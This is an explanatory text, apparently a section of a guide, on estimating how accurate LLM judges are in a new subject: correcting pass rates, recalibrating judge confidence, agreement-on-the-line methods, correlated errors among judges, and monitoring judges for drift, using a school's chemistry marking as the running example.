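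The Rogan–Gladen correction can even be less precise than ignoring the evaluator and estimating the true rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods, and their formula implies that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can be more precise only if both are above about 0.85. At 0.90, it is more precise when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision.

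### Recalibrating a judge's confidence

Some judges give a probability that an answer is correct instead of a verdict. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether an adjustment to a judge's probabilities learned in one domain works in another, using 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarization.

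One such adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the log odds of every probability by the same number. Dividing by 2, for instance, turns 0.9 into 0.75. Another, Platt scaling, also adds a constant. The table shows how often each method made the probabilities worse in the main experiment with eight small judges.

| Adjustment | Learned in another domain | Learned from 16 local labels |
|---|---|---|
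| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The 9% and 34% that Afrin and Shihab contrast in their summary come from different methods. With temperature scaling, local labels made little difference. The choice of simple adjustment seems to have mattered about as much as the source of its labels.

Labels from the new domain may matter more for better judges, which have less to gain from a rough adjustment. Platt scaling fitted on other domains made Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain never did. This result comes from one judge, with only 40 questions per domain.

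A judge's scores can also be right on average while adding almost no information. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted LLM judges' scores to match workers' ratings, which reduced the average error to nearly zero. But the best adjusted scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. A constant that ignored the judge estimated the share of responses workers would accept about as well as the adjusted scores did. A school should therefore check that its adjusted evaluator still distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

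### Accuracy on the line

Labeling costs money, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of accuracy without any labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this for calibration with two imaginary domains in which every case looks the same, but a quarter of the answers are correct in one domain and three quarters in the other. Without labels, a method can't tell the domains apart, so it must give the same probability for both and be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

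Label-free methods must therefore assume something about how the domains are related. One assumption comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort images or other data into categories. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained thousands of classifiers on one set of images and tested them on another. When they transformed the accuracy percentages with a standard curve and plotted one set against the other, the points usually fell close to a straight line. For satellite images from later years, accuracy on the original images explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on the new ones.

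This is strong evidence that models' ranking can carry over even when their accuracy falls. But the tests included both very weak and strong models, which makes a close fit easier. There were also exceptions. Among models that were 95% accurate at detecting tumors in tissue images, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%.

Finding the line normally requires labels in the new domain. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered a way around this for neural networks:

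1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the old images and how often it agrees on the new ones.
2. Fit a line to these agreement rates.
3. Use that line to convert each model's accuracy on the old images into a prediction for the new ones.

For a model with 95% accuracy on the old images, this line predicts 88.6% accuracy on one new set of images. The line through the models' actual accuracies gives 87.9%. Where the agreement rates fit a line well, Baek and colleagues could predict accuracy to within about two percentage points on average. The agreement rates didn't fit a line well on the tumor images, so a user would have had reason not to trust the prediction there.

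### When the line bends or reverses

Later work found cases where the relationship does not hold. Classifiers can learn to use a misleading clue, such as a color that happens to go with a particular digit. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that with such clues, agreement rates were higher than accuracies, so agreement would overstate the models' accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), misleading clues combined with many wrong training labels reversed the relationship, so models that were more accurate on the old images were less accurate on the new ones.

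*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) produced a reversal with 1,000 correctly labeled images. The researchers chose the images to have this effect, so the result shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

The method also needs models that differ enough from one another. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that it can work for large pretrained models adapted to a task, but only if the set of models is carefully constructed. These studies all tested classifiers. A school with three or four LLM judges also has far too few to fit a reliable line.

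### Judges that make the same mistakes

A school might instead take agreement between two judges as a sign that both are accurate. If the judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, made independent errors and each had accuracy a, they would agree on a² + (1 − a)² of the answers, and the school could solve for a.

Shared errors make this calculation misleading. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was 91% to 93% accurate on a set of paired answers, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose two judges in chemistry are each 80% accurate and their errors have that correlation. They would agree on about 86% of answers, and a school that assumed their errors were independent would conclude that each was 92% accurate.

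Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error rate is the same as for

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent judges. For the three leading judges this is 1.4. Ten judging setups built from five weaker models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company, so buying from several suppliers doesn't solve the problem.

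Kohli found a similar pattern with nine judges on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong. Some of these may not be clear errors, because the accepted answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

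A judge can also share errors with the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

Disagreement between two judges is more informative about their accuracy than agreement. If they give opposite right-or-wrong verdicts on 30% of chemistry answers, their average accuracy can't be above 85%, however their errors are related. A school can use this limit to reject a pair of judges without marking any answers, but it needs marked answers to approve a pair.

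### Reputation in online work

Employers on freelancing websites also have to judge how well a good record in one kind of work predicts performance in another. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, studied over a million completed tasks on oDesk, a large freelancing site. They assumed that each worker has a separate, hidden quality in each category of work, and estimated it from the worker's past ratings by category and the ratings of people with similar work histories.

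Kokkodis and Ipeirotis predicted workers' performance more accurately than simpler uses of feedback did; the largest improvement was 25%. They conclude that websites should show different reputation scores for the same worker depending on the job. So a worker's record in other job categories can help predict performance, but how much weight to give it depends on the categories. However, the ratings measured employers' satisfaction with the work, not how accurately workers could judge work.

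In *How reputation transfers*, Leung and Ng (2013) found that a good reputation helped freelancers more when their experience was relevant to the new category, and a bad reputation hurt them less when that category was further from their past work. Employers would behave this way if they expected freelancers with less relevant records to be closer to average, as the school did when it used ten extra points in history to predict three in chemistry.

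### Choosing where to test

The best place to test an evaluator is the domain where it will be used, and even 50 answers from that domain are far more useful than another history test. If the school has to test elsewhere, it should use several subjects that require similar knowledge, and keep the format and source of the answers the same. The usual checks on an LLM judge, such as swapping the order of two answers, are still useful but can't replace testing on answers from the new domain.

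With results from four subjects, the school can also measure how well its predictions transfer. It can predict each evaluator's score in one subject from their scores in the other three, then repeat this for each subject. If the predictions typically miss by 10 points after allowing for noise in the tests, the old results count as about 20 chemistry answers, not 80. Four subjects give only a rough estimate of the typical miss, but using it is better than assuming a figure.

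If the school plans to correct a pass rate, the test needs enough right answers to estimate sensitivity and enough wrong ones to estimate specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then choosing the rest with the approximate rule

wrong answers / right answers = (1/observed pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

For the chemistry example, the ratio is about 1.8, which means 65 wrong answers and 35 right ones in a test of 100. The school shouldn't use the evaluator's verdicts to find these answers, because that would distort the error rates the school is trying to measure.

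Checking whether an old adjustment is safe to reuse is usually a poor use of these labels. Afrin and Shihab devised a test that can prove an old adjustment has failed in a new domain. Even with 1,024 labels, the test detected only 13% of the failures, whereas 16 labels were often enough to make a new adjustment that helped.

### When to retest

A company can change an LLM judge without telling its users. If chemistry scores then fall, a school using the judge can't tell whether the students' work got worse or the judge got harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-marked answers and regularly having the judge mark some of them again. The answers and human marks never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones must come from the judge.

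Frequent checks cause false alarms if each one uses the usual 5% significance level. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In Li's experiments, checking in this way after every new result produced false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It raises an alarm only when the bets have multiplied the starting stake by 20, or by more if the method tracks several criteria. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often one checks. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs.

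The school should rerun its fixed set of history answers regularly and whenever it changes the judge or its instructions. That set can't show whether the judge is worse at chemistry or whether students have begun making a new kind of mistake, so the school should also mark a fresh sample when the subject, the type of question, the mark scheme or the source of the answers changes.
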